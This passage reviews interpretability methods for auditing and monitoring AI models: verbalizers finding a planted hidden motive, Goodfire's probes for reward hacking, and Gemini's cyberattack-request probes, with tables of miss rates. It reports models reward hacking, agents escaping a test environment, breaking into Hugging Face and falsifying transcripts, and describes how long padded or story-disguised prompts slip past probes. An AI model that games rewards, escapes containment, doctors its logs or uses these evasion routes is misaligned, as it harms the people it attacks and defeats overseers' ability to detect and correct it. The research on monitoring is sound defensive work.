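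Anthropic also tested the verbalizer by auditing a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motive. AI agents equipped with the verbalizer could identify the motive's root cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. The test had two advantages that a real audit might lack. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights contained knowledge of the planted material. It also read a layer just before the middle, where earlier work had located the relevant feature. Verbalizers that read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned some of the individual behaviours but not the central concept. Opus 4.6's verbalizer reads at about that later depth, so it could miss a state visible only in the middle layers.

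### Goodfire's probes for cheating

Verbalizers require too much computation for routine monitoring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to use one on every token of a single transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A probe, by contrast, needs only a small calculation on activations that the model has already computed.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes for reward hacking, which means earning the reward for a task without doing what the task's designer wanted. For example, an agent might steal the answer key or exploit a bug in the grading program. Goodfire tested three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. The paper's description of reward hacking also includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying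 remembered solutions, so the rates depend partly on how broadly one defines a hack.

Goodfire built the underlying contrast direction from simple synthetic code examples. It reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that monitors of written reasoning miss. A case where the probe raises an alarm but the written reasoning looks innocent supports the second claim only if other evidence, such as the agent's code, confirms the hack. Otherwise it could be a false alarm.

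Goodfire tested whether the model internally represents that it is cheating by looking for the web texts that most activate the direction. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than to be fast in use. Another was about a program that turned aerial photographs into maps and hid information in them for later use. Neither text resembles the training examples, so the direction probably represents something broader than a pattern specific to synthetic code.

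However, both texts are about cheating, and a model isn't cheating when it reads them. The test is evidence that the direction represents the concept, but not that the model applies it to its own conduct. Li and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising a harmful request and giving a harmful reply. A stronger test would compare the probe's scores for an agent that cheats and one that reviews somebody else's cheating. If both scores were equally high, the probe would be detecting the topic.

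### Gemini probes and very long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed figures on how well a monitor works when its inputs change. The probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training prompts were short, but some test prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens because the researchers attached harmful or ordinary requests to large collections of code.

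A probe that averages its score over all *n* tokens fails on such prompts for a simple reason:

s = (w · h₁ + w · h₂ + … + w · hₙ) / n

Suppose every token of a 50-token attack scores 10 and every token of ordinary code scores −1. The attack alone averages 10. With 900,000 tokens of ordinary code attached, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for harmless code.

Taking the highest score instead of the average prevents this dilution, but with 900,000 tokens there are many more chances for a harmless token to score high. As a compromise, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then uses the highest of these averages.

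| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% |
| Average weighted by learned importance | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 43.39% |
| Same, with long prompts in training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 35.50% |
| Highest single-token scores (one version) | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.52% |
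| Highest ten-token average (selected probe) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 20.65% |

The weighted average missed about 10% of attacks in short prompts but 88% in long ones, so a test on short prompts alone would have hidden the problem. Adding long prompts to the training data fixed this but made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe did nearly as well without long training prompts. The researchers chose it after comparing test results, which may flatter it slightly, but the difference between its 3% miss rate and the weighted average's 88% is far too large for this to matter.

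Even with the length problem solved, the selected probe missed 42% of attacks in which Gemini 2.5 Pro hid the request inside a story and 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation. No method was best on every kind of input, so a probe's accuracy on one kind is weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

Kramár and colleagues found that a probe's design affected its error more than its random seed did. They trained each probe with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error, which reduced test error by a median of 0.003 compared with the median seed. The best design's error was 0.039 lower than that of the simple average.

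The results informed probes that Google DeepMind has since deployed in Gemini to detect attacks. People can label a request as an attack by reading it, so the probes are easier to validate than readings of suspicion or intent, and using them doesn't require any claim about what Gemini believes.

### Why rare events cause false alarms

Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a monitor catches 90% of attacks while flagging 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, the results would be:

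| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or 0.9%. If half of all attempts were reward hacks, 99% of the alarms from a monitor with the same detection and false-alarm rates would be real. A monitor that works well on benchmarks full of cheating could therefore produce almost entirely false alarms when used to detect a rare kind of misconduct.

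In the first example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half the alarms to be real. By a standard approximation, zero false alarms in *n* harmless cases shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*, so the developer would need about 33,000 harmless requests without a false alarm to confirm a rate that low.

When setting a probe's threshold, Kramár and colleagues give a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. For harmless questions about cybersecurity, they give a false alarm less weight than a miss. The probe they selected flagged 6.71% of the short prompts of this kind, so much of the burden of false alarms would fall on people who study or practise computer security.

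A second monitor can help filter out false alarms. If another monitor with the same error rates reviewed every alarm in the example, and its errors were independent, 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones would remain. In practice, both monitors may make errors on the same requests, which would reduce the benefit. Kramár and colleagues use a related method, in which a probe classifies the clear cases and a language model reviews the uncertain ones. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars are wide.

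### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Most of this evidence comes from companies reporting on their own models or methods. The Opus 4.6 cases are also selected examples, so they don't show how often a description suggested a plausible cause that turned out to be wrong. An auditor would need that rate to decide how much to trust a new description.

Outside investigators often have access to much less. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's 91-page report doesn't contain the word "activation". *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and couldn't query the main model involved, which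 OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers.

METR also found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. Even with access to the weights, investigators would need the original tokens or activations saved at the time, because running the model on an altered transcript gives activations for text the model may never have processed while it acted.

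Outsiders can test the method with the public autoencoders for open models, but they would need access to Opus 4.6's activations to repeat the audit of that model.
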